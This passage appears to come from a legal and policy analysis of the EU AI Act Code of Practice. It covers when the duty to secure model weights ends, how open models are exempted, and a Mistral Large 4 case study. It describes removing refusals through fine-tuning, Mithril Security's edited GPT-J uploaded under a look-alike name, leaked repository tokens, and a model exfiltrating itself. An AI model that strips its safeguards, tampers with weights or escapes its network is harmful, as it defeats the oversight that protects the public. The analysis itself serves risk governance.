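**Base models and refusal-free variants.** The base model is the model after pre-training but before the developer trains it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. People who have the published weights can often remove the refusals cheaply by fine-tuning, so stealing the base model may add little to what they can already do. Stealing a variant given extra training in dangerous tasks, like those OpenAI made from gpt-oss, would add much more.

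**Later checkpoints.** These are usually the most important versions to protect. DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024, and on 20 January 2025 it published R1, a reasoning model trained from the same base. By DeepSeek's own measurements, V3 solved 39% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition and R1 solved 80%. On the Commission's broad definition, they would be the same model. If publishing V3 had ended the duty for both, R1's weights would have needed no protection during the 25 days between the two releases. (The Act's duty did not yet apply, and V3 took only about a third of the compute at which the systemic-risk presumption begins.)

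Earlier checkpoints are usually weaker than the published model, so many of them will fall under the exemption for weaker models.

### Weights withdrawn after release

In April 2024, a Microsoft team published the weights of WizardLM-2 and took them down within about a day, explaining that it had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. People who had already copied the weights uploaded them again.

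Measure 4.2 lists withdrawing or recalling a model among the steps a signatory takes if the risks turn out to be unacceptable. The Code has no rule that revives the security duty after a withdrawal. That is reasonable when copies are circulating, because neither withdrawal nor recall retrieves them.

Treating the duty as ended is less reasonable if the company removes the files after ten minutes and the host's logs show that nobody completed a download. The company then still has a secret to keep, and the Code's emphasis on purpose favours continued protection. The case for protection is stronger still if an employee uploaded the wrong file by mistake, because the Code counts accidental leakage as an insider threat and the company never decided to publish. In both situations, the company should assume that the duty continues until it has good evidence that an outsider holds a full copy. This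 should take little extra work, since the protections were in place the day before.

### The end point and the model's lifecycle

Commitment 6 begins with a promise of protection "along the entire model lifecycle", but its security duty ends at publication. The Commission defines the lifecycle to include the time when a model is on the market and in use, which for an open model could last for years after publication.

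The same phrase appears in the European Commission's *Recital 115*, but there it follows the words "if appropriate", which Commitment 6 leaves out. Those words probably reconcile the Code with the recital, because guarding the secrecy of a public file achieves nothing and is therefore hard to call appropriate. The Code seems to replace the recital's general qualification with a specific point at which the duty ends.

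The argument that publication ends the security duty works for secrecy, but not necessarily for everything else Article 55 covers. The article's text, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, sets no end point and requires protection for the model's physical infrastructure as well as the model. Under the European Commission's *Recital 114*, providers owe this protection whether they supply the model on its own or as part of a product. A company that publishes a model and also runs it in its own chatbot may therefore still have to secure its servers.

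A signatory can probably stop guarding the secrecy of published weights without much legal risk. A provider that has not signed could probably argue successfully that secrecy no longer serves a purpose. It would find it harder to defend dropping all security for the model.

Other valuable material stays secret after a company publishes a model's weights. Recital 115 mentions securing algorithms and data sets. A thief who obtained the company's training code and data could use them to build a stronger model than the published one. The model-specific protections in Appendix 4 almost all concern parameters, so the Code gives companies little guidance on securing this other material.

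### Keeping the official copies intact

After publication, an attacker can no longer steal the weights, but can still alter them. If someone replaces the files on a popular model's official page, thousands of companies may download the altered version.

In 2023, the French company Mithril Security showed how hard such a change can be to notice. It edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. The model otherwise behaved almost normally, and its score on a standard benchmark barely changed. Mithril uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which leaves out the "h" in EleutherAI.

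That trick relied on users misreading a name. Later the same year, the security firm Lasso found more than 1,600 working access tokens for Hugging Face in public code. A token works like a password for software, and some of these would have let an intruder change files on official pages, including those of Meta's Llama 2. Lasso reported the problem, and there is no sign that anyone had used the tokens to alter a model.

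Downloaders can check a file with a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the file's contents. Changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint. But an intruder who controls the page that displays the fingerprint can replace that too. A digital signature is safer because the company signs the fingerprint with a private key, and downloaders check the signature with a public key they get from somewhere else. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025.

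A signature proves that a file is the one the company signed, but not that the company's training data was clean. It also does not cover the compressed copies that other people make, which many hobbyists use instead of the originals. Even after publication, the company has to keep its private key and repository accounts secure for as long as people rely on the official copies.

No EU text expressly requires providers to protect the official copies of published weights against tampering:

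- **The Code.** Changing the files on an official page involves unauthorised access, which Commitment 6 covers, but its mitigations end for those weights at publication.
- **The Act.** Article 55(1)(d) is the best legal basis. The Act does not define cybersecurity, but in ordinary usage it includes protecting data against alteration. Together with recital 115's reference to the whole lifecycle, this makes a good case that a provider must take reasonable care of its official copies.
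- **The rules for high-risk AI systems.** Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 76* covers attempts by outsiders to alter how a system behaves, including by attacking its training data or the trained model. These rules apply to whoever provides the high-risk system, which may be a company that downloaded the model.
- **The Cyber Resilience Act.** According to Mondaq's *Zooming in on AI 18 cybersecurity requirements for AI systems*, this law covers connected devices and some software. It defines software as computer code, and a file of weights is mostly numbers, so it is doubtful whether the law covers weights published on their own. Its main duties begin in December 2027.

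Under the Guidelines, the AI Office expects reports of serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model", and tampering with a widely used official copy could easily count as one. A signatory might therefore have to report an attack that its security commitments no longer required it to prevent. Signing the files and securing the accounts take little effort, and a provider would be unwise to omit either just because Commitment 6 has ended.

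California's SB 53 also ties the security duty to release, though less clearly. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It does not define "unreleased". Because it also requires developers to publish each model's "release date" when they deploy it, including through an API, a developer could argue that launching an API makes the weights "released" even though nobody outside can download them. The better reading is that "unreleased" describes the weights themselves, but the Code avoids the problem by referring to public download. SB 53's definition of a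 critical safety incident is not limited to unreleased weights, so if someone tampered with a published model and the change led to death or injury, the developer would have to report it within 15 days of discovering it.

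## Deciding to publish, and the duties that remain afterwards

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it no longer has to keep them secret, but it loses most of its means of correcting a mistake. It therefore has to justify publishing with evidence it gathers beforehand. Under Recital 112 of the AI Act, early notification is especially important for models that a provider plans to release as open source, because compliance may be harder after release. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, which predates the final Code, says that providers of systemic-risk models "may need to assess and mitigate systemic risks" before an open release.

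In its Guidelines, the European Commission expects providers to assess risks continuously, and more thoroughly "before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model". Publishing the weights is surely one of those decisions, because it cannot be undone. The Commission's later FAQs do not explain how a provider can meet its obligations once the weights are public.

### What a company must show before it publishes

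Measure 4.1 of the Code, as Zacherl reproduces it, requires a signatory to set tiers for each systemic risk. A tier is a measurable level of risk, defined mainly by what the model can do, and at least one tier must lie above the level the model has reached. The signatory must justify how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Every signatory must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; humans losing control of a model; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The signatory chooses the acceptable level for each risk and defends that choice to the AI Office, because the Code does not set one.

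The company must also leave a safety margin to allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. A company that has published the weights needs a larger margin, because it mostly cannot respond to these problems when they appear, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. The Code lists release strategies and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the sources of systemic risk, though it does not state outright that publishing the weights calls for a larger margin.

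Suppose a company will not accept a score above 60% on a test of dangerous biology. Its finished model scores 15% because it refuses most of the questions. Without the refusals it scores 45%, and after the company's specialists train it further on the subject, it scores 52%. If outsiders can reach the model only through the company's servers, the company can base its safety argument on the 15% score, provided the refusals are hard to get around. If it publishes the weights, it has to start from 52% and ask whether better tools or training methods could raise the score above 60% while the weights are in circulation.

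The Code's rules on testing support starting from the higher figure. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and the Code lists fine-tuning as one way to do this. The Model Report must compare the risks with mitigations in place to the risks once testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable. If they are not, or if the signatory can foresee that they soon won't be, it must first make sure that they "are and will remain acceptable". This is demanding for an open release, because the signatory has to forecast what other people will be able to do with the weights. The word "soon" limits how far ahead it must look, although the Code doesn't specify a period. A model can fail this test for open release but pass it for release through an API,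 where the signatory keeps its filters and can cut off customers.

Independent outside evaluators normally also have to test the model. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, so a company should expect to wait at least a month for the results. If a proper search finds no qualified evaluator, the company may continue without one but must account for the added uncertainty.

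A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already passed a full assessment or was on the market before the Code. The signatory's model must have similar or lower benchmark scores and no materially different way for the risk to arise. A company that plans to publish its model should not use one available only through an API as its reference, because people can retrain the published model without anyone noticing, even if the two score the same.

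### Safeguards on a downloaded copy

Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how the company releases the model. It gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of such pressure. Several mitigations the Code suggests depend on the company controlling the servers.

| Safety mitigation | On the company's servers | On a downloaded copy |
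|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Built into the model | Still built in, but people can supply the missing knowledge |
| Checking requests and answers | The company runs and updates the checks | Works only if the user chooses to run it |
| Training the model to refuse | Stops many users, with other checks behind it | People can often undo it with further training |
| Limiting access to vetted users | The company can expand or withdraw access | Ends when anyone can download the weights |
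| Offering safety tools to other developers | The company can build them into its service | Helps developers who want to use them |

"Sufficiently robust" probably does not mean that every safeguard must withstand fine-tuning. The purpose of the mitigations is to keep the risk acceptable. If a model could not do serious harm even without its refusals, fragile refusals are good enough. If the company's case depends on the refusals, it has to show that they survive publication, and the evidence so far suggests that this is very hard. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, review earlier attempts to make models resist tampering and report that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undid them. (In each step, the training software adjusts the weights once.)

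### Testing a model as an attacker might leave it

When deciding whether to publish gpt-oss, OpenAI tested deliberately dangerous versions of the model instead of relying on its refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made these versions, which it did not release. For biology, the researchers used tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on exercises in breaking into practice systems. They then compared the results with those of other open and closed models.

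The retrained versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High", the level at which its internal policy requires strong safeguards. gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available from open models, but it did not increase them substantially. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the same level. A later section on marginal risk discusses how much weight a company should give that comparison.

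This is the kind of evidence that Measure 4.1 calls for. OpenAI has better training methods than almost any attacker, so its failure to produce a highly dangerous version is informative. But OpenAI tested its own model against its own threshold, and the study covers only two of the Code's four risks. The result also reflects only what skilled people could do in August 2025, while the weights remain available to anyone with later tools.

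gpt-oss was also an easier case than many of the models that Article 55 covers. OpenAI reported about 2.1 million hours of training on Nvidia H100 chips for the larger version, which suggests roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the systemic-risk threshold. For a more capable model, the same test might well show that the company should not publish.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

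O'Brien and colleagues tried to build a safeguard that still works after a model is published. They work mainly at EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They filtered dangerous material out of the data before training so that the model would never learn it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied how strictly they filtered the data.

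The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. About 92% of the documents in the main training phase passed. The strictest version discarded every flagged document. A milder version did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a small language model decided which flagged documents to remove. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

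The researchers then trained the filtered models further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, across 10,000 steps. The models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with existing safeguards added after training, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

The results are promising, but there are important limits to what they show:

- The researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. They did not test whether the models could help someone build a weapon.
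- A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone put in front of it, for example through a search tool. A further safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences withstood attacks that combined supplied information with further training.
- The models were small. At 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, each took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, around 1/440 of the systemic-risk threshold. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from neighbouring subjects.
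- The attack used only about 0.05% as much text as the original training, so a well-funded attacker could go a good deal further.

A company also has to choose filtering before the large pre-training run, often long before it decides whether to publish, because it cannot remove documents from training that has already finished. A model that knows little about dangerous viruses will be less useful to legitimate users such as vaccine researchers. One of the Code's recitals encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". Filtering will probably work less well in cybersecurity, because the skills needed to attack software overlap so much with ordinary programming.

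For a systemic-risk model, filtering looks more useful as an addition to the safety margin than as the main justification for publishing. The decision should depend more on tests of the model after a determined effort to retrain it, because those tests measure what an attacker could obtain.

### When an API launch comes first

Suppose a signatory launches a model through an API and publishes the same weights six weeks later. The API launch places the model on the market, so the company's Model Report is due then. Measure 7.6 determines whether the company must assess the risks again before publishing the weights.

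That measure requires an update if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. The examples include a material change in how people use the model and a material change in its "affordances", meaning the opportunities that its surroundings give it, such as access to tools. Publication of the weights is not listed as an example, but it probably meets at least one of these two. The Code lists release strategies under "model affordances and other systemic risk sources", without making clear whether they are affordances or other sources.

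Whether the company needs a full new assessment depends on what it wrote in its first report. If it accepted the risks because it could filter answers and ban customers, publication removes the basis for that decision, and a new assessment is needed. If it had already tested the model as though the weights were public, including after hostile fine-tuning, and the six weeks revealed nothing unexpected, its justification still holds. The Code does not require signatories to repeat assessments that remain appropriate. Because the first report must describe the versions the company is going to make available, a company with a firm plan to publish should have covered the open release from the start.

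The timing is less clear, but a company should finish the new assessment before it publishes the weights. When a company deliberately changes a model and puts the change on the market, it must finish the assessment and the report first. A company might argue that publishing identical weights changes only the distribution, so it may update the report "within a reasonable amount of time". This argument is weak because Measure 7.6 also covers changes that "will" happen, so the grounds for an update exist as soon as the company decides to publish. Measure 4.2 separately forbids making the model available while the risks are unacceptable, and an assessment finished after publication could no longer affect the decision to publish.

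The AI Office may not receive the complete report until the weights have been public for weeks. A signatory normally has five business days after approving an update to give the AI Office access. It can delay by up to 15 business days if it promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. Neither the Act nor the Code requires the AI Office to approve a release in advance.

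The API period produces useful evidence about common kinds of misuse and unexpected abilities, but little about rare disasters. If customers attempted one serious misuse a year on average, six weeks would pass without an attempt about 89% of the time (e^(−6/52) ≈ 0.89). People who want to modify the model or avoid attention also have good reason to wait until they can download it.

### Monitoring without usage logs

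Under Measure 3.5, signatories must keep gathering information about a model after it goes on the market. It receives no usage logs from copies on other people's machines, but the Code suggests several methods that do not need them:

- channels for anonymous reports, and rewards for people who find flaws
- public leaderboards and support for outside research
- searches of software repositories, known malware, forums and social media

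If the company also uses the model in its own products, it must monitor the model there too.

These methods mostly reveal what people do in public. The company can find out that someone has uploaded a version with the refusals removed, or that researchers have discovered a new ability. It is unlikely to notice a small group preparing an attack offline, which is the more worrying case for biological weapons. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that a published model is safe.

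Publishing a model makes independent research easier, because signatories must give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, and a public download provides it. Signatories must also provide the version of that model with the fewest safety mitigations, which evaluators will not get from the ordinary download. Neither requirement applies to similarly safe models. Other than in exceptional cases, a company may hold back an evaluator's findings for at most 30 business days. It can use that time to fix a flaw in a model on its own servers, but for downloaded copies it can only warn users and prepare a corrected version, which they might not install.

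Under the Code, the monitoring period lasts until the model's "retirement" from being made available on the market. A company could therefore take down its official files and claim that its monitoring duty had ended while thousands of copies remained in use. The AI Office would probably not accept this claim, because the European Commission counts a model's use as part of its lifecycle.

### Reporting harm that the company did not see

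Under Measure 9.3, an initial report is due within two days if a model led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within ten days for a death, and within 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, which it may never learn if someone used a downloaded copy.

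Signatories must look for such incidents in police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and make it easy for users and people who modify the model to report problems. Their own reports should explain, as far as they know, what caused the incident, including the requests and answers that contributed to the harm. If a copy of the model was running offline, perhaps only investigators who have seized the machine will have that information.

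The European Commission reads the Act's reporting duty as covering incidents that a model leads to "directly or indirectly", so harm caused through another company's product can count. Who answers for a modified model is a separate question. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a reporting template and made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should help publishers of open models, who may have to report harm in which they played only a remote part.

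An incident report can influence later releases, although it cannot disable the copy that caused the harm. Measure 7.6 gives a serious incident, even one involving only a similar model, as an example of grounds for updating the Model Report. If someone used one company's open model in an attack, other signatories with similar models would have to consider whether their own justifications still held. A company that had not yet published its model could take the attack into account before deciding whether to do so.

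### Withdrawal and recall

Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal aims to stop further supply, while recall aims to get a system back from the organisations using it or to disable it. For open weights, withdrawal would mean taking down the official files. A provider can easily do this, but it has no technical means of recalling the weights.

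The provider may have no legal way to make people delete the model either. OpenAI published gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants permanent and irrevocable copyright permission to people who keep to its terms. OpenAI therefore cannot use its copyright to make them delete the model if it later proves dangerous. Another provider could write a licence that ends if the Commission orders a recall, but people who intend harm would ignore its terms.

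Withdrawing a model would still make businesses in the EU less likely to build new products on it, and large hosting sites would probably cooperate. But Article 93 applies to providers, so the Commission would need another legal basis to make a repository delete copies that other users had uploaded. Such copies can appear almost immediately, as happened with WizardLM-2.

Timing matters even more because of how the AI Office prefers to work. According to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions are insufficient. This is reasonable for a model on a company's own servers, because the company can still change or withdraw it after weeks of talks, but people could download an open model many thousands of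 times in those weeks.

The AI Office therefore has most influence before publication, and the European Commission expects its discussions with providers of systemic-risk models to start early in development. A staged release gives the Office a particularly good opportunity to act, because the model is already on the market during the API period. Even on the narrow reading of the Act, the Commission has power over the model at that point, and a restriction could still stop the weights from becoming public.

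## The exemption for models weaker than an open model

A model can also become exempt from Commitment 6 without the company publishing or deleting anything. In the text that Zacherl reproduces, this happens if the model's capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. The exemption assumes that a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free. A later section examines whether that is true.

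The exemption probably matters most to companies that train large models but trail the leaders, because the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, regardless of how it compares with other models. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter wrote that they had expected the chapter to cover only about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. They did not give this as the reason for the exemption, but the exemption would spare the providers of many of those models from the Code's security measures.

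### What makes a model inferior

The Code does not specify whether a model must be weaker overall or weaker at each dangerous task. Suppose a closed model scores 70 on a test of dangerous biology and 50 on a test of coding, while the best open model scores 55 and 80. The closed model has the lower average (60 against 67.5), so it would be exempt if only overall ability counted. But someone who stole it for help with a biological weapon would get a better tool than the open model.

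The wording gives the overall reading some support. Appendix 2, which sets out a different comparison between models, expressly requires tests of both general and risk-specific capabilities. Commitment 6 mentions neither, so a signatory could argue that the drafters left the choice to the company. But Appendix 1 lists capabilities one by one, including offensive cyber capabilities and those that help people acquire weapons, and Commitment 6 is meant to keep systemic risks acceptable. The better reading is that the open model must be stronger at every capability that matters to a systemic risk. A closed model that is weaker at all of those should still qualify even if it is better at an unrelated task, such as transcribing music.

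If a second open model scores 75 on biology and 35 on coding, the two open models together beat the closed one on both tests, but neither does so alone. The Code requires "at least one model" that is superior, so a company can't qualify by combining the strengths of several. This seems stricter than the exemption's purpose requires, since most thieves could download whichever open model suited them.

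A company also has to compare what the models can do, which a test score may not show. In CyberGym-E2E-AA, a test run by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, a model must reproduce and patch a real software flaw. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, the open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 79%. The leading closed models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0% and 1%, and Artificial Analysis marks both as declining some tasks. A thief who has the weights can train the refusals away, so the company should compare the models with their refusals removed rather than take these scores as evidence that the closed models are worse at hacking.

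A base model raises the same problem, since it may fail a test that it would pass after a little fine-tuning. The Code requires testers to draw out a model's full abilities in the main risk assessment. The exemption does not refer to that rule, but it would make little sense to apply a weaker one here.

A model that only equals an open one does not qualify for the exemption, which covers only inferior models. This is odd, because stealing it would add no more risk than stealing a slightly worse one. But the strict rule does prevent a company whose own model leaks from using the leaked copy to exempt the original, because a model is not inferior to itself.

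Small differences are also hard to measure. If two models answer 60% and 64% of 200 questions correctly, and the results are independent, the standard error of the difference (its typical size from chance alone) is about 4.9 points, so the 4-point gap could easily be luck. A company would need a gap of nearly 10 points to be reasonably confident that the models really differ, although giving both models the same questions can reduce that figure. Some cybersecurity tests are much smaller, such as Cybench, which has 40 challenges, so solving one more raises the score by 2.5 points.

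### Which open models count

The Code's glossary limits which open models a company can use for the comparison. It defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and only the phrase "AI model" includes others. Commitment 6 uses "model" alone, so on a literal reading the open model must itself be a systemic-risk model. An open model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP would not count unless the Commission had designated it.

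A company could reply that the exemption should depend on what else a thief could use, and that a strong open model is just as useful to a thief whatever its legal class. This argument fits the exemption's purpose. But the glossary defines a "similar model" as one "with or without systemic risk", which shows that the drafters added those words when they wanted to include both kinds. A cautious company would compare its model with an open model that is clearly classed as having systemic risk.

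The comparison is between single versions, so a company cannot combine the biology score of one fine-tuned variant with the coding score of another. It also cannot use a weak version's scores to justify ending protection for a stronger one.

The exemption does not account for how easy a model is to run. A company might have a small model that runs on a laptop and is slightly weaker than an open model that needs several data-centre processors. The small model would be exempt, even though stealing it would give a thief an advantage over using the open model. For example, the thief could run it without a cloud provider that might notice.

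The exemption does not require the open model's provider to have published it lawfully. The provider may have skipped the risk assessment that the Act requires, or someone may have leaked the weights. If thousands of people already hold the leaked model, a thief gains little by stealing a weaker one.

A leaked model is still a poor basis for the exemption. To test it, the company would have to download and use weights it knows were taken without permission, which may infringe the owner's trade-secret rights. Takedown notices might also make the files hard to find, and the company would then have to show that the public could still get them. If the leaked model were the company's own, the AI Office would have good reason to resist an exemption that resulted from the company's poor security.

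### A stricter comparison elsewhere in the Code

The Appendix 2 test, which lets signatories skip some work for "similarly safe or safer" models, requires much more evidence than the Commitment 6 exemption does.

| | Commitment 6 exemption | Appendix 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Result needed | The model is inferior | Its scores are lower or equal, within a negligible margin of error; minor increases that add no material risk are allowed |
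| Capabilities compared | Unspecified | General ones and those specific to the risk |
| Other model | Any downloadable systemic-risk model, on the literal reading | A safe reference model that the company knows well |
| Allowance for uncertainty | None specified | A sufficiently wide safety margin |
| Safeguards and behaviour | Not mentioned | No known difference that would materially increase the risk |
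| If the other model stops qualifying | No rule | Six months to find another or do the skipped work |
| Justification in the Model Report | Not expressly required | Required by Measure 7.3 |

Appendix 2 also applies to each risk separately, whereas the Commitment 6 exemption applies to all the risks or none. Under Appendix 2, a model can be similarly safe for cyberattacks and still need a full assessment for biological weapons.

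The two tests differ partly because they serve different purposes. Appendix 2 lets a company rely on an earlier finding that a model was safe enough, so it matters that somebody assessed that model properly and that the company understands how it works. A company can have the weights of another developer's open model and still lack the information about its training needed to understand it. The Commitment 6 exemption depends only on whether a thief could already get a more capable model, so it can apply even if the open model is unsafe.

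Measure 7.3 sets out what the Model Report must contain on security. It does not expressly require a signatory that relies on the exemption to name the open model or provide the scores comparing the two models, so some signatories may leave the security part of the report nearly empty.

Other measures partly fill this gap. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for accepting the systemic risks, and the Code lists vulnerability to theft among the sources of those risks. Under Measure 10.1, signatories must track their key risk management decisions and be able to show them to the AI Office on request. A company that uses the exemption should therefore keep a dated record of the two versions it compared, the tests, the results and their uncertainty. Without that record, the company would struggle to prove months after a theft that the exemption had applied on the day it happened.

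### What the exemption removes besides secrecy

The exemption covers all of Commitment 6, including protections that do more than keep weights secret, such as checks for tampered training data, sandboxes around models and a security team that responds to intrusions.

These protections remain useful even when a stronger open model is available. An intruder with access to a company's servers could alter the weights behind a chatbot that millions of people use, and the open model would not protect those people. A model that copies itself out of its company's network may also cause harm, for example by attacking other systems, even if its weights are worth nothing to a thief. The exemption would fit its purpose better if it removed only the measures against theft and leaks.

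A signatory still has a reason to take these precautions, because it must keep the risk of losing control of a model at an acceptable level. The duty to report stolen weights has no exemption for weaker models, so a signatory would have to report the theft even of weights it had not promised to protect.

Article 55(1)(d) of the Act contains no exemption for weaker models. The European Commission describes codes of practice as measures that providers may use to comply with their obligations, and on that view the Code can't narrow the Act. A court could therefore find a signatory's security inadequate even if the signatory had applied the Code's exemption correctly. A company that hasn't signed the Code can't invoke the exemption. It would have to argue that little protection is "adequate" for a model that adds so little to what people can already download, and that argument would be much easier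 to make about theft than about sabotage.

Many companies would save little by using the exemption, because the same access controls, monitoring and security staff usually protect all the models on a network. A company with even one model that isn't exempt would still need them. The exemption is most useful to a company whose best model is weaker than an open one.

### How long a leading closed model stays covered

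A frontier company can usually expect an open model to overtake each of its models eventually. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put the lag on cybersecurity tasks at four to seven months. No newer estimate appears to cover the models released since then.

At that pace, a closed model that leads the field when it launches on 1 January would need protection until about May, or as late as August if its most dangerous ability is hacking. The company must also protect the weights before launch. If the model overtook the best open model three months before launch, during training or testing, Commitment 6 would cover its weights for about seven to ten months in all. The exemption may apply to earlier checkpoints, because they are weaker than the best open model.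 A company that relied on this would have to test its checkpoints often enough to notice when one overtook the best open model, and waiting until then to install the protections would be risky.

An average lag can't show whether a particular model is exempt on a particular day. Suppose open models took 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 months to overtake five closed ones, an average of four months. A company that dropped its protections four months after each launch would do so a month too early for one model and five months too early for another.

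The lag of open models behind closed ones also varies by benchmark. In November 2024, Epoch AI found that it had ranged from 5 to 22 months. Such estimates usually record when an open model matches a closed one, while the exemption requires the open model to be better. They also describe the strongest closed models, but a company whose model was already behind at launch may qualify at once.

The lags are still useful for planning, since they suggest that a leading developer should budget for security throughout a model's first year and then test whether the exemption applies. Each new version needs its own comparison, so a developer that releases a stronger model every few months will always have at least one to protect.

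### Mistral Large 4

Mistral Large 4 is a good test of the exemption because it was available through an API for about three weeks before its weights became public. Mistral launched a preview on 6 October 2026. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reported that the company planned to publish the weights on 27 October, and news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that they have been on Hugging Face since 29 October. Mistral has signed the Code, so Commitment 6 covered the weights during those 23 days, provided that the model is a systemic-risk model and that the exemption did not apply.

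**Whether it exceeds the threshold.** Mistral's documents do not show how the company classifies the model under the Act, according to news.at. The model has about a trillion parameters but uses only a fraction of them at each step. It consists of 128 specialised parts called experts, of which four and one shared expert work on each token. Mistral (2026) gives 52 billion active parameters, and only those count in the usual formula. To reach 10^25 FLOP, the company would have had to train the model on

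10^25 ÷ (6 × 52 billion) ≈ 32 trillion tokens

Mistral does not appear to have published the number, but 32 trillion would not be unusual. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors for roughly two months. Each can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. At full speed for 60 days, they would perform about 4.9 × 10^25 operations. Processors never run at full speed in training, and mixture-of-experts models tend to use them less efficiently than other models. At 30% of full speed the total would be about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 20% about 1.0 × 10^25. Mistral Large 4's training compute therefore plausibly exceeds the threshold, but it could also be slightly below.

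Even above the threshold, Mistral could contest the classification because its model trails the leaders. If it succeeded, it wouldn't need the exemption.

Tom's Hardware lists scores on version 4.3.2 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of general ability. At least five models with public weights score higher than the preview. The last column shows the result of the same formula for each of them.

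| Model | Index score | Active parameters | Training tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46 | 42 billion | 40 trillion |
| GLM-5.3 | 45 | 40 billion | 42 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 44 | 104 billion | 16 trillion |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42 | 18 billion | 93 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39 | 16 billion | 104 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 38 | 52 billion | 32 trillion |

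If the exemption depends on overall ability, the preview looks exempt. On the literal reading of "model", however, it is doubtful that the two Flash models are valid comparators, because they would have needed an extraordinary amount of training data to reach the threshold. Kimi K3 is the safest comparator. An earlier Kimi model, K2, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and a similar amount would bring K3 almost to the threshold.

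The answer is less clear if the open model must be stronger at each dangerous capability. On cybersecurity, the preview was probably inferior to MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scoring 50 against MiMo's 56 on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, which combines three tests. The preview led on one of them, CyberGym-E2E-AA, by 82% to 79%, but that small lead is weak evidence that Mistral's model is better at hacking, especially as it scored clearly lower on the other two. Tom's Hardware gives no cyber scores for Kimi K3, and neither index measures help with biological weapons or the manipulation of large populations. Published scores therefore can't establish that the exemption applies on this reading, although Mistral may have run the missing tests itself.

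Mistral kept training the model after the preview. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that three weeks of reinforcement learning (training in which software rewards successful attempts at a task) raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41%, one point above GLM-5.3. The benchmark tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. The newer weights were a separate, unpublished version while Mistral prepared them for release, so the preview's scores could not exempt them.

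On the general index, the final model scores 26 at its "high" setting, barely above the preview's 25, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page. A company that watched only this score could easily have missed the improvement in an ability that matters for cyberattacks.

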